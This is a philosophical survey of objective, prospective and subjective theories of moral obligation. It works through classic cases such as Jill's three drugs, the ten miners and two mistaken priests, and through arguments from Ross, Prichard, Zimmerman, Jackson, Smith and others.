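# Objective and Subjective Accounts of Moral Obligation

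## What the question is and what "subjective" means in it

A theory of moral obligation explains what makes an act one that a person ought to do. Of the leading theories, consequentialism bases obligation on an act's results, Kantian ethics on whether everyone could act on the same principle, and virtue ethics on the character that the act displays. In their classic forms, all three make obligation depend on the facts, as Jonathan Spelman points out in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017). But people are often wrong about the facts, and sometimes about morality too. Philosophers disagree about whether such mistakes change what a person ought to do.

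The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross first defended an objective account of obligation and later a subjective one. Suppose someone borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that the borrower does his duty if and only if the book arrives, however carelessly he packs it. Nine years later, in *Foundations of Ethics*, he held that the borrower's duty is only to aim to get it there. He credited the change of mind to H. A. Prichard's article "Duty and Ignorance of Fact". Michael J. Zimmerman, who tells this history in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007), rejects both answers. He thinks the borrower ought to do whatever is most likely to get the book there.

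### Two priests

A harder case than the lost book is a priest who is about to kill a prisoner on an altar and sincerely believes he must. This case has two versions.

The first priest believes that the sun will fail unless someone dies today. If the sun did fail, everyone would starve, and he would gladly let the prisoner go if he thought it would keep shining without a death. His mistake is a factual one, like mistaking a poisonous powder for medicine.

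The second priest knows that the sun will rise whatever he does, so a lesson in astronomy, which could stop the first priest, would not stop him. He expects no harvest or victory in return for the killing, and he knows what it will do to the prisoner. He believes that the god simply deserves blood and that giving the god what it deserves is a duty. Suppose also that the god exists and that the priest is right about its nature and wishes. His error is then a moral one, because he has a false belief about what matters morally, or how much, that doesn't rest on any factual mistake.

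Real people who have killed for their religion may well have made both mistakes. The examples here use invented priests who each make only one, because several of the views below treat the two mistakes differently.

### Three views of what a person ought to do

Objectivism is the view that an agent's obligations do not depend on her beliefs or evidence. Prospectivism is the view that she ought to do what is the best bet given her evidence. Subjectivism is the view that her obligations depend on what she actually believes.

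In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman describes objectivists as holding that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if it is her best option, and subjectivists as holding that she ought to perform it if and only if she believes it is her best option. An option is something she can do. He first states prospectivism roughly, as the view that she ought to perform the act that is probably best. His refined version replaces this with the "prospectively best" option, which he explains as the one that it is most reasonable, from the moral point of view, for her to choose (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book).

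The meaning of "best" here depends on one's moral theory. A consequentialist can read it as "best in its results", a virtue theorist as "best in the compassion or courage it displays", and someone who thinks in terms of rights as "best in giving people what they have a right to". Zimmerman intends each of the three views to combine with any of these theories, so the dispute is separate from the more familiar one between consequentialists and their critics.

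*Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, by Peter A. Graham, gives a case that shows where the views differ. Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen is standing next to a light switch. Chen believes, and all her evidence indicates, that flipping the switch will turn on the light, help Gomez and do nothing else. In fact, flipping it will set off a bomb and kill twenty innocent people.

Objectivists generally say it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, because doing so will kill twenty people. Subjectivists generally say it would not be wrong, because Chen believes it will hurt nobody. Prospectivists agree with the subjectivists here, because Chen's evidence supports her belief. If she has a duty to help Gomez when helping has no downside, then both subjectivism and prospectivism imply that she ought to flip the switch.

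Because Chen believes exactly what her evidence supports, her case cannot distinguish prospectivism from subjectivism. Zimmerman gives another case that does. Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her indicates that C would be best. Jill ought to give A according to objectivism, B according to subjectivism, and C according to prospectivism.

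The first priest's evidence may or may not support his belief. Perhaps everyone he trusted taught him that the sun needs feeding, and nothing in his experience counts against it. Or perhaps he has lived through ten years without a sacrifice and seen the sun come up every morning. A prospectivist has to know which history is his before saying what he ought to do, but a subjectivist doesn't, as long as the priest believes the same thing in both cases.

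### What a "best bet" is

Most people who must act under uncertainty have no firm belief about which option is best. They have something more like odds. The usual way to turn odds into a verdict is expected value, which Brian Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, writes for moral purposes as follows:

EMV(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | A) · V(Oᵢ)

Here A is an act and the Oᵢ are its possible outcomes. P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and V(Oᵢ) is how morally good or bad that outcome would be. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the products gives the act's total. The alternative with the highest total is the best bet.

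Holly Smith's *Subjective Rightness* has a case that fits the formula well. An airplane has hit a skyscraper, and Pete, a security guard, must tell the office workers how to get out. He believes that the elevators have an 80 percent chance of stopping before they reach the ground, and that people on the stairs have a 50 percent chance of escaping before the building collapses. If there are a hundred workers and every life counts equally, the stairs have an expected value of 50 lives saved and the elevators 20. Pete sends everyone to the stairs. The building collapses and kills them all, though the elevators would have run long enough to save them.

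Objectivism implies that Pete ought to have chosen the elevators. A subjectivist who uses expected value says he ought to have chosen the stairs, and a prospectivist agrees if the odds Pete assigns match his evidence. The expected value formula suits consequentialism, and Hedden doubts that every moral theory will fit it. It is still useful here because it has two inputs, and anyone defending a view of obligation has to say where each comes from.

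### Factual beliefs only, or moral beliefs as well

The probabilities may come from the agent's own beliefs or from her evidence. The values may also come from her beliefs or evidence, or they may be the true values, whatever she thinks of them. Subjectivism therefore has two forms. On facts-only subjectivism, only the agent's beliefs about non-moral facts count, and one applies the true moral standard to them. On full subjectivism, her moral beliefs count too.

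Ross distinguished two accounts of subjective rightness in 1939, as Zimmerman explains. On the first, an act is right if it would in fact be the most suitable act, supposing the agent's situation were as she thinks it is. On the second, an act is right if she thinks it is the most suitable. Ross adopted the second, which is full subjectivism.

The two accounts agree in many ordinary cases but disagree about the second priest. His situation is just as he thinks it is, and killing the prisoner does not suit it, so facts-only subjectivism implies that he ought not to kill. Full subjectivism implies that he ought to, because he thinks that killing suits his situation. The accounts can agree about the first priest. If the sun really were about to fail, the true moral standard might require killing one person to save everyone. But some moral theories forbid killing an innocent person whatever is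 at stake, and if one of them is true, facts-only subjectivism implies that the first priest ought not to kill either.

Prospectivism divides in the same way. Spelman calls a version "half-hearted" if it combines the agent's evidence about descriptive facts with the actual moral truth, and "full-blown" if it uses her evidence about morality as well. The table lists all five positions.

| View | Source of the probabilities | Source of the values | The first priest | The second priest |
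|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | None needed; actual outcomes count | Moral truth | Ought not to kill | Ought not to kill |
| Half-hearted prospectivism | Evidence | Moral truth | Depends on his evidence about the sun* | Ought not to kill |
| Full-blown prospectivism | Evidence | Evidence | Depends on his evidence about the sun and about morality | Depends on his evidence about what the god deserves |
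| Facts-only subjectivism | Beliefs | Moral truth | Ought to kill* | Ought not to kill |
| Full subjectivism | Beliefs | Beliefs | Ought to kill | Ought to kill |

\* Provided that the true moral standard requires killing one person when the alternative is that everyone dies.

Hedden similarly distinguishes three senses of "ought". What a person objectively ought to do does not depend on any uncertainty she has. What she subjectively ought to do depends on her uncertainty about descriptive facts, but not on her uncertainty about morality. What she "super-subjectively" ought to do depends on both. His example of factual uncertainty is someone who has pills to offer a friend with a headache but cannot tell whether they are painkillers or rat poison. His example of moral uncertainty is someone who knows exactly what would follow from having an abortion and from not having one, but is unsure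 whether having one is permissible.

Abelard Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, sorts norms of action the same way under different names. A doctor who does not know whether a risky drug will cure or kill is uncertain about a descriptive fact. A diner who hesitates between chicken and falafel because she does not know whether animals have moral status is uncertain about a normative fact. "Descriptively subjective" norms take account of only the doctor's kind of uncertainty, while "normatively subjective" norms also take account of the diner's. Podgorski groups what a person believes with what her evidence supports, so his scheme, unlike the table, does not separate subjectivism from prospectivism.

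Both writers are concerned with people who are unsure, whereas the priests are sure but wrong. Moral uncertainty differs from moral error, but the distinction carries over to their case, since being certain of something can be treated as giving it a probability of one. Hedden's subjective "ought" then corresponds to facts-only subjectivism and his super-subjective "ought" to the full kind.

### Labels, and whether there is one question

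Writers in this field use "subjective" and "objective" differently, so the labels can mislead. Graham uses "Subjectivism" for the view that an act's moral status depends entirely on how things seem from the agent's perspective, and he allows "how things seem" to refer to either the agent's beliefs or the agent's evidence. He uses "Objectivism" for the view that an act's moral status depends entirely on how things are apart from that perspective. He calls the mixed view, on which both kinds of fact matter, "Ecumenism".

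Much of what other writers call subjective counts as Ecumenism in this scheme. Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher whose work shaped the recent debate, holds a facts-only view, on which wrongness depends on the agent's beliefs about non-moral matters together with the real values of the outcomes she has in mind. Graham classifies Jackson as an Ecumenist, while Spelman classifies him as a subjectivist. Graham also classifies Zimmerman as an Ecumenist, because Zimmerman's theory makes obligation depend partly on what options the agent has, which is an objective matter.

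"Subjective" had an earlier meaning than any of these. Smith notes that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called an act subjectively right when the agent believes it to be right. Most philosophers now call an act subjectively right when it is best in light of the agent's beliefs about her circumstances. The second priest's killing is subjectively right in Sidgwick's sense, but whether it is subjectively right in the current sense depends on whether "best" means what the priest takes to be best.

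With so many senses in use, the parties may be talking past each other. Perhaps Chen objectively ought to leave the switch alone and subjectively ought to flip it, and there is nothing further to dispute. Some philosophers hold that "moral obligation" is ambiguous in this way. Hedden, more cautiously, identifies three possible senses that may interest theorists and takes no stand on whether the English word has exactly those.

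Zimmerman and Graham both think that a single question remains. Zimmerman imagines Jill asking an all-knowing friend which drug she ought to give her patient. The friend answers that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B, and prospectively C. Jill can give only one drug, so she still needs to know which "ought" to act on. Graham likewise identifies the question by imagining a morally conscientious person, someone especially concerned to avoid doing wrong, who asks while deliberating what it would be wrong for her to do. Objectivists, prospectivists and subjectivists offer rival answers to her question. Their disagreement can be real even if "ought" also has other uses. It concerns overall obligation, which is what a person ought to do after weighing, say, a promise against an injury that she must repair.

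### Subjectivism about moral truth is a separate view

In other parts of philosophy, "subjectivism" means a view about the nature of morality. The essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes one form, on which what you should do ultimately depends on your own patterns of care and concern, suitably idealised, and not on any independent "normative reality". This report uses "attitude-dependence" for the general view that the attitudes of a person or a society fix the moral truths themselves.

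A philosopher can be a subjectivist about obligation and reject attitude-dependence, as the later Ross does. In *Foundations of Ethics*, he holds that an agent ought to do what she thinks is most suitable to her situation, but her thinking so does not make it suitable, and she can be mistaken. On this view, the second priest has a duty to kill and a false belief about what the god deserves.

The reverse combination is also possible. Suppose that moral truth rests on what each person would care about after full reflection, and that a nurse would then care above all that her patients live. She gives one of them an injection that she believes, on excellent evidence, to be medicine, but it is poison. Her concerns determine that the patient's survival matters, but not what is in the syringe, so someone who holds this theory can say that the injection was wrong because it contained poison. On this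 view, the nurse's obligation depends on her attitudes but not on her beliefs or evidence about the syringe. The theory is therefore objectivist about her factual error, even though it makes moral truth depend on attitudes. From here on, "subjectivism" refers only to the view about obligation.

### Wrong, blameworthy, and less than best

Saying that an act was wrong is different from saying that the person who did it deserves blame. Graham credits the most famous use of this distinction to G. E. Moore, who held in *Ethics* (1912) that right and wrong depend on an act's actual consequences. Moore considered a man who takes every possible care to choose the best course of action, but whose choice turns out badly because of an accident he could not have foreseen. Moore concluded that the man acted wrongly but is not to blame. He argued that when we ask whether someone deserves blame, we are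 asking about another act, our blaming him, and the answer may differ from our answer about what he did.

Wrongdoing with an excuse of this kind is called blameless wrongdoing. Graham's example is a man who leaves a cloakroom with a jacket identical to his own and has no way of knowing that it belongs to someone else. On the objectivist account he violates the owner's right, but indignation at him would be inappropriate. If Chen flips the switch, she is in the same position, though the results are far worse. The objectivist can also say that Chen would deserve blame for *not* flipping it, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to do a kindness that has no downside.

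A person can also be to blame for an act that turns out to be right. In another of Smith's skyscraper cases, a guard named Joan, who has a grudge against her ex-husband, directs the staff of his firm to the elevators because she believes the elevators will fail. The elevators keep working, and everyone who takes them survives, while the stairs would have been fatal. Judged by its outcome, Joan's act was right, but she is very much to blame for it.

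Subjectivists have less need to distinguish wrongdoing from blameworthiness. Spelman, who defends full subjectivism, thinks that with some further assumptions the view implies that an act is wrong if and only if the agent is blameworthy for it, so blameless wrongdoing never occurs. "The priest did wrong" therefore implies that the priest deserves blame when Spelman says it, but not when an objectivist says it.

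Finally, what is obligatory differs from what is best. The words "ought" and "should" apply more broadly than "obligated". Spelman observes that a person should perhaps give more to charity without being obligated to, because the gift would go beyond duty, and that she ought to keep her elbows off the table because etiquette, not morality, requires it. He reserves "morally best" for the act that is in fact best. A doctor might justifiably believe that a drug will cure her patient when it will actually kill him. On Spelman's view, she does what she is obligated to do if she prescribes it, but doing nothing would have been morally better.

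In the altar case, too, a full subjectivist can say that the second priest is obligated to kill and still hold that it would be far better if he put down the knife. An objectivist who accepts Zimmerman's formulation cannot separate the two judgements, because on that formulation the priest's obligation is to take the best option he has.

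## Imagined cases in which the agent is ignorant of the facts

Objectivists can call Chen a blameless wrongdoer if she flips the light switch and sets off the bomb. They can say the same about Luke, a doctor in an example that Spelman borrows from Graham's earlier work. Luke's patient has a painful but nonfatal disease. One of Luke's syringes holds the cure and the other a lethal poison, but the labels are swapped. Objectivism implies that Luke ought to inject the liquid that he believes will kill his patient.

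Spelman finds that implausible, but an objectivist who has already accepted the verdict on Chen has no new reason to concede. Chen and Luke are both mistaken about what their acts will do. A harder case for objectivism involves someone who is not mistaken and knows exactly which facts she is missing.

### Jill's three drugs

Frank Jackson described such a case in his 1991 article "Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection". Jill, the doctor in Zimmerman's example, first appeared there, in a different situation. Her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

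Jackson's point is easier to follow with numbers, though it does not depend on their exact values. Suppose that relief is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and death −1000, and that drug A is certain to bring relief.

| Drug | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Relief | 90 |
| B | Complete cure or death, equally likely | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450 |
| C | Complete cure or death, equally likely | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450 |

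On these figures, Jill would have to be more than 99 percent sure that B was the cure for B to be a better bet than A. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reports Zimmerman's own, milder figures, which are 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure and −100 for death. The safe drug then scores 40 and each of the others −25, so the recommendation is the same.

Jill plainly should give John drug A. Prospectivism implies this, since A is the best bet on her evidence. Objectivism implies that she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure. Subjectivism gives the right answer only if it is formulated carefully. On Zimmerman's formulation, an agent ought to do what she believes is her best option. Jill believes that A is *not* her best option, so this formulation implies that she has no obligation to give it. A subjectivist needs to say instead that an agent ought to do what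 she believes is her best bet.

### Ten miners

In *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, Dorsey (2012) discusses a similar case from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and nobody above ground knows which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block the shaft that holds the miners, all ten survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, each shaft fills halfway and only the miner lowest down drowns.

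Blocking neither shaft saves nine people for certain. Blocking one saves ten or none, with equal chances, so the expected number of survivors is five. The rescuers should leave both shafts open unless they are more than 90 percent sure where the miners are. This case requires fewer assumptions than Jill's, because we only have to count each life equally and don't have to decide how a rash compares with a death.

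Jill and the rescuers both choose an option that they *know* is not the best one available, but not everyone who acts in ignorance knows this. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Zimmerman's 2014 book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, describes a doctor who can either prescribe penicillin for an annoying but nonfatal condition or do nothing. As far as she knows, penicillin might be a cure or a poison. It is in fact a cure, so objectivism implies that she ought to prescribe it. But if she is an objectivist and plays safe by doing nothing, she does not think that she is doing wrong, only that she does not know what she ought to do. By contrast, if objectivism is true and Jill knows it, she knows that giving drug A is wrong.

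### The argument from conscientiousness

Jackson used Jill's case against versions of consequentialism that make obligation depend on actual results. As Spelman reconstructs the argument, Jill should prescribe A, so she is morally obligated to prescribe it, but these theories imply that she is not. Spelman adds that the same reasoning counts against any theory that makes the rightness of some acts depend on their results, as most ethical theories do.

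The argument's weak point is the step from "should" to "morally obligated", since not everything a person should do is an obligation. Zimmerman's version avoids that step by starting from the morally conscientious person's concern not to do wrong.

1. A morally conscientious person never does what she knows to be morally wrong.
2. A morally conscientious person in Jill's position would give drug A, even if she knew all the moral facts.
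3. If objectivism is true, giving drug A is wrong, and a person in Jill's position who knew all the moral facts would know that it is wrong.
4. Therefore, objectivism is false.

The third premise follows from the definition of objectivism. Jill knows that giving A is not her best option, because she knows that one of the other drugs is better, even though she doesn't know which. The second premise is also hard to deny, because giving B or C would mean accepting an even chance of killing a man in order to clear up his skin completely.

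Smith quotes Zimmerman's wording of the first premise, that conscientiousness "precludes deliberately doing what one believes to be overall morally wrong". Zimmerman doesn't hold that a conscientious person must always believe her act is right, because sometimes she has to act before she has a view. His premise therefore applies only when the agent has concluded that the act is wrong, so it doesn't cover the penicillin case.

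### Preferring a small wrong to the risk of a great one

Krister Bykvist rejects the first premise in "How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away With It", a paper that Dorsey quotes. He argues that a good moral agent cares about how serious a wrong is as well as whether an act is wrong. In cases like Jill's, the difference in value between a minor wrong and a major one is much greater than the difference between a right act and a minor wrong. She should therefore prefer a minor wrong to a major one more strongly than she prefers a right act to a minor wrong.

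In Jill's case, if drug B is the cure, giving A falls short of the best option by 10 and giving C falls short by 1,100. So giving A is sure to be a wrong of size 10, while guessing between B and C has an even chance of being no wrong or a wrong of size 1,100, which averages 550. The rescuers choose between losing one life for certain and losing five on average. In cases like these, the option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected value. An objectivist can therefore recommend the same option as a prospectivist and still call it wrong.

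Smith gives a separate reason to doubt the first premise. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to risk doing wrong. If Jill's evidence makes it 0.9998 probable that objectivism is true, she thinks that giving the safe drug is almost certainly wrong, yet she would still be wisest to give it, since the other drugs are so dangerous. The same holds at 0.99998, and the probability could go on rising indefinitely. Zimmerman's argument requires that a conscientious person give the safe drug at every one of these probabilities but refuse to give it once she is certain of objectivism, and Smith can find no reason why she should behave this way.

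The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who sets out a reply similar to Bykvist's on the objectivist's behalf, points out that it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong, but" while handing over a harmless drug. That is true, but objectivists already accept other odd verdicts, such as the one about Luke's syringes. The argument from conscientiousness was meant to give them a reason to change their minds that did not depend on how odd a verdict sounds. Bykvist explains why someone who cares about avoiding wrong would knowingly do a minor wrong. Given that explanation, the first premise looks like a good rule for ordinary life that fails in unusual cases. Normally a person who knows that an act is wrong can find another that she knows is permissible, but Jill can't.

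The reply also works only for some objectivists. It requires some wrongs to be worse than others, and a theory can identify the best act without specifying how much better it is. Dorsey discusses Allan Gibbard's example of a bet on a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $800 for tails. To work out what you objectively ought to do, you need to know how the coin will land and that more money is better than less. To decide sensibly before the toss, you also need to know how badly losing $800 would hurt you and how much good the $1,000 would do. An objectivist who holds that every wrong is equally forbidden has nothing comparable to offer Jill. Dorsey does, because his theory gives moral reasons different weights and combines those weights with the strength of the agent's beliefs. Even so, he takes no firm stand on whether to reject the first premise or to give up the idea that objective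 obligation settles whether someone did the right thing.

### Graham's defence

According to Spelman, Graham responds to Jackson by agreeing that Jill should give A but denying that this "should" is a moral one. He takes it to be a pragmatic "should", which implies nothing about her obligations. An analogy in Graham's later book helps to explain how an objectivist could choose well under uncertainty. Graham imagines someone who cares only about her own well-being and accepts hedonism, the theory that how well off she is depends on the pleasures and pains in her life. Hedonism does not make her well-being depend on what she believes, but she can still use it when she is unsure what will happen. She can value each possible outcome by the pleasure and pain in it, then apply a reasonable decision theory to those values. Graham sees no reason why a morally conscientious person could not use an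 objective moral theory in the same way. Jill would use the moral theory to assign the values in the table and the decision theory to choose the drug with the highest expected value.

This explains well how an objectivist doctor could end up giving the right drug, but it explains less convincingly what would be wrong with giving another one. If Jill picks B on a whim and it happens to cure John, objectivism implies that she did exactly what she ought to have done. Graham can add that she chose irrationally and deserves blame, but her fault seems to be more than bad decision-making, because she gambled with someone else's life. Elinor Mason, whom Spelman quotes, says of such cases that "risk has found its way into rightness". An objectivist has to say instead that the risk matters to how we assess Jill's character, not to whether she acted rightly.

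Spelman calls the pragmatic reading implausible and offers his own test, which relies on the words "moral obligation". After Jill prescribes A, a better-informed doctor tells her that B would have cured John. She might well say, "I guess that means I should have prescribed drug B." Spelman thinks she would not say she had violated a moral obligation, and he takes this as evidence that she had not. He gets the same result with Amanda, a hotel guest who sees smoke coming from a room and pulls a fire alarm. Someone has wired the alarm to a bomb, which kills several people, though the fire alone would have hurt nobody. In hindsight Amanda should not have pulled the alarm, but she would not admit that she had violated an obligation. Spelman concludes that "should" has an objective sense that "moral obligation" lacks.

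Spelman anticipates the objection that people are too proud to admit to such things, and answers that we judge Jill and Amanda the same way from outside. A better objection is that saying someone violated a moral obligation usually means, in ordinary speech, accusing her of something, and nobody thinks that Jill or Amanda deserves an accusation. Objectivists agree that neither woman is to blame, so they can explain why the phrase sounds wrong without giving up the claim that each failed to do what she ought. Spelman's test may therefore be detecting our views about blame.

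So the drug case does not refute objectivism, but it shows that objectivists need a standard besides objective obligation to explain why Jill should choose A. Many philosophers accept two standards and say that Jill has both an objective and a subjective obligation. This proposal depends on what the concept of obligation is for.

### When the doctor cannot tell what her evidence supports

If the argument from conscientiousness worked, it would be a problem for prospectivists too. Smith shows this with another doctor, Harry, whose patient Renee has a moderately serious tremor. Harry can do nothing, prescribe Treatment F, or prescribe Treatment G. Renee might recover whichever he chooses, but she might lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand if he prescribes F, or her right hand if he prescribes G. Smith values a cure at 10, no cure at −10, and the three losses at −20,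 −100 and −150. Harry has no way to estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value.

Smith suggests probabilities that would make the colleague's statement true. If Harry does nothing, Renee might have a 20 percent chance of recovery and a 90 percent chance of losing the use of her foot, which gives an expected value of 2 − 8 − 18 = −24. Treatment F might have a 90 percent chance of curing her and a 1 percent chance of costing her the use of her hand, which gives 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. Harry doesn't know these probabilities, but he does know that the worst possible result is −30 if he does nothing, −110 with F and −160 with G.

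Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor in Harry's position would do nothing, following a "minimax" rule, which favours the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Yet the doctor knows from his colleague that prospectivism requires something else. If a conscientious person never does what she knows to be wrong, prospectivism must be false for the same reason that objectivism was supposed to be.

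The intuition is weaker in Harry's case than in Jill's. Jill knows that drug A will help, while Harry has been warned against doing nothing, and his only reason to do nothing is a comparison of the worst cases. But Zimmerman accepts that Harry will do nothing if he is conscientious, so Zimmerman has to answer the argument.

Smith calls it a "wild conclusion" that minimax is the true account of obligation, because one could presumably invent another case in which the agent knew too little even to apply minimax. In her view, if the same argument can be used against each standard in favour of a less demanding one, it does not establish any of them.

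Spelman's version of the case is closer to Jill's. Harry has read the literature and believes that doing nothing is a much better bet than prescribing drug F or drug G. His colleague tells him that he has misjudged his evidence, which makes one drug a much worse bet than doing nothing but the other a slightly better one. She has to leave for an emergency before she can tell him which is which. Choosing a drug at random would be as reckless for Harry as for Jill, yet prospectivism seems to require him to prescribe the one his evidence favours.

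### Zimmerman's reply

At first Zimmerman offered people like Harry little help. Zimmerman (2006) concedes that there may be little useful to say to someone who does not know what her obligation is and asks what to do. In his 2008 book he says that someone who does not know what is prospectively best still ought to do it. Smith objects that this undercuts the appeal of prospectivism, which seemed better than objectivism because Jill could apply it without knowing which drug was the cure.

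In his 2014 book he changes his account of evidence instead. He distinguishes the evidence available to a person from the evidence the person has actually availed himself of, and says that only the latter bears on his obligations. These obligations therefore depend on what the person justifiably believes. Harry's available evidence favours one of the drugs, but he has not worked out which, so this does not affect what he ought to do. He is justified in believing that doing nothing is his best bet, so he ought to do nothing.

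This revision deals with Harry's case, but the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that it has surprising consequences in other cases. Suppose you must choose at once between two acts that could do equal good. One of them might also be disastrous, so you decide you must do the other. Then you find you have a moment to think, realise that the disaster is very unlikely and that the riskier act is more likely to do good, and change your mind. On Zimmerman's revised view, your first judgement about your obligation was correct, and your obligation changed when you stopped to think. It would be natural to say instead that your first judgement was mistaken.

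In a more troubling example, jurors convict an innocent man because unconscious racial bias leads them to misread the evidence, although the defence has refuted the case against him. If all the evidence they possess counts, they plainly ought to have acquitted him. On the revised view, what they ought to have done depends on which beliefs remain once their unjustified ones are removed, and it is hard to say which those are. The revised view has trouble even with Ross's borrowed book. A borrower who has completely forgotten his promise may have no justified beliefs that make returning the book his best bet, and the view then implies that he has no obligation to return it.

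A prospectivist could avoid these results by again counting all of a person's evidence. She would then have to say either that Harry ought to prescribe a drug that he cannot identify or, following Bykvist, that a conscientious person may knowingly do a minor wrong. But if she uses Bykvist's reply in Harry's case, she can no longer use the argument from conscientiousness against objectivists.

### From evidence to belief

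Zimmerman's revision brings prospectivism closer to subjectivism, because it no longer lets a person's obligations depend on facts about his evidence that he has never taken in. Spelman argues that Zimmerman should adopt subjectivism outright. He first points out that Zimmerman treats "the evidence of which a person avails himself" and "what he justifiably believes" as equivalent, although they differ when someone reasons badly from evidence that he has considered. On the first description, that person ought to do whatever the evidence supports, but on the second, he has no justified belief about what to do and so apparently no obligation. Spelman assumes that Zimmerman would prefer the first.

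Spelman then describes a third version of the drug case. Harry considers some evidence and concludes that doing nothing is a much better bet than either drug. His colleague tells him that this conclusion is unjustified on that evidence, but again she has to leave before telling him what the evidence does support. Spelman holds that it would be unreasonably risky for Harry to try to do what he would be justified in believing best, since he does not know what that is. Spelman thinks Harry ought to do what he actually believes is his best bet, even though he knows the belief is unjustified. He concludes that anyone who gave up objectivism because it permits unreasonable risks should give up prospectivism for the same reason.

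Unlike Jill's case, in which everyone can see that drug A is safe, this version has no clearly safe option. The only reason to think that doing nothing is safer than prescribing a drug is Harry's own conclusion, which his colleague has just told him is unjustified. If he has another good reason to think it safer, such as a general reason not to prescribe drugs whose effects he has misjudged, he is justified after all in believing that doing nothing is now his best bet, and Zimmerman can agree that he ought to do nothing. If he has no such reason, it isn't obvious that doing nothing is less reckless than prescribing F or G.

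Subjectivism also has difficulty with Smith's original case, in which Harry cannot assign any probabilities. If his "best bet" is the option he estimates to have the highest expected value, he has no best bet, and Spelman accepts that an agent with no belief about what is best has no obligations. A subjectivist could instead define the best bet as whatever Harry thinks wisest overall, in which case he ought to do nothing. But a prospectivist can reach the same answer by defining it as whatever Harry is *justified* in thinking wisest. Smith's case therefore doesn't clearly favor subjectivism over prospectivism.

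One could also compare the two views directly, using cases in which a person's actual beliefs differ from the beliefs she ought to have. Smith, in *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, defends the actual-belief view, though only as an account of subjective obligation, and warns that many such cases prove less than they seem to. A physician's assistant named Brad confuses two migraine drugs and injects one into a muscle instead of a vein. He did not read the label, which would have shown him his mistake, and the patient loses her arm. Brad seems to have acted wrongly even by the standards of subjective obligation, which suggests that his sincere belief was not enough to justify the injection. Smith replies that he had a better option even given what he believed. He knew how much was at stake, and he could have checked the label first without losing anything.

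To avoid this complication, she describes a case in which the time for checking has passed. A gunman interrupts a doctoral examination and puts two handguns on the table, one loaded and one not. Linda, the student's supervisor, has a minute to inspect them. Then she must fire one at the student, or the gunman will shoot everyone in the room. She panics and does not look. When the minute is up, her only basis for choosing is her belief that guns of type A misfire slightly more often than type B. She fires gun A, which is loaded, and the student dies. If obligation depends on what a reasonable person would have believed after inspecting the guns, Linda ought to have used B. If it depends on what she did believe, she ought to have used A, although she also ought to have looked earlier.

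Smith reports that people on each side have strong intuitions about Linda and keep them when others disagree. The case also tests only one version of the appeal to evidence, which counts the evidence a person should have gathered. Zimmerman counts only the evidence a person has, and Linda had none about which gun was loaded, so his prospectivism implies, as Smith holds, that she ought to have used A.

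### What changes when the mistake is moral

The first priest could face a choice like Jill's. Suppose he is no longer certain about the sun, but thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it will fail unless he kills the prisoner, and that ten thousand people will starve if it does. Sparing the prisoner would lead to ten expected deaths, and killing him would lead to one. If the true moral standard permits killing one person to prevent more expected deaths, killing is his best bet by his own estimate, but it would not be if he thought the chance was one in a million. Whether or not objectivists are right about obligation, his uncertainty about the sun affects what it makes sense for him to do.

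No such adjustment affects the second priest's case, because he is sure what the killing will do and is right about it. His mistake is about value, the other input to the expected value formula. He might value giving the god its due at 1,000 and the prisoner's life at 100, and if those were the true values, killing would be the best choice. Jill, Harry and the rescuers don't make this kind of mistake. They all know that a cure is better than relief and that almost anything is better than a needless death, so using the agent's values gives the same result as using the true ones. Facts-only subjectivists and full subjectivists can therefore agree about all of these cases, which give neither side a reason to change its mind about the second priest.

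## Arguments from what obligation is for

Jill's choice of drugs does not force objectivists to give up their view, because they can say that she prefers a small wrong to the risk of a great one. Their critics also ask what people need the concept of obligation for, and whether a concept that takes no account of the agent's state of mind could serve that purpose.

H. A. Prichard argued in this way in his 1932 lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact", which changed Ross's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, he led the group of Oxford moral philosophers to which Ross belonged between the wars. Ross repeats the lecture's main steps in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), and calls the reasoning conclusive.

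### Prichard's argument from knowledge

Moral rules usually require us to bring something about, such as another person's recovery. Prichard observed that we can do this only indirectly. If a man has fainted, I can shout, which may or may not revive him. To know that I have a duty to revive him by shouting, I must know that he has fainted and that shouting would revive him. I may not know the first, and Prichard thought I can never know the second, however good my reasons for expecting it. So if duty depends on the facts, I can never know that I have any particular duty.

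He also inferred that nobody could ever do an act because she knew it was her duty, that a person might be sure she ought not to do an act that was in fact obligatory, and that she might do her duty without suspecting that her act would have the effect that made it a duty.

Ross adds that objectivism still allows us to know general rules. I can know that *if* shouting would revive a man, I ought to shout, just as a student of geometry can know what would follow if the figure on the page were a triangle.

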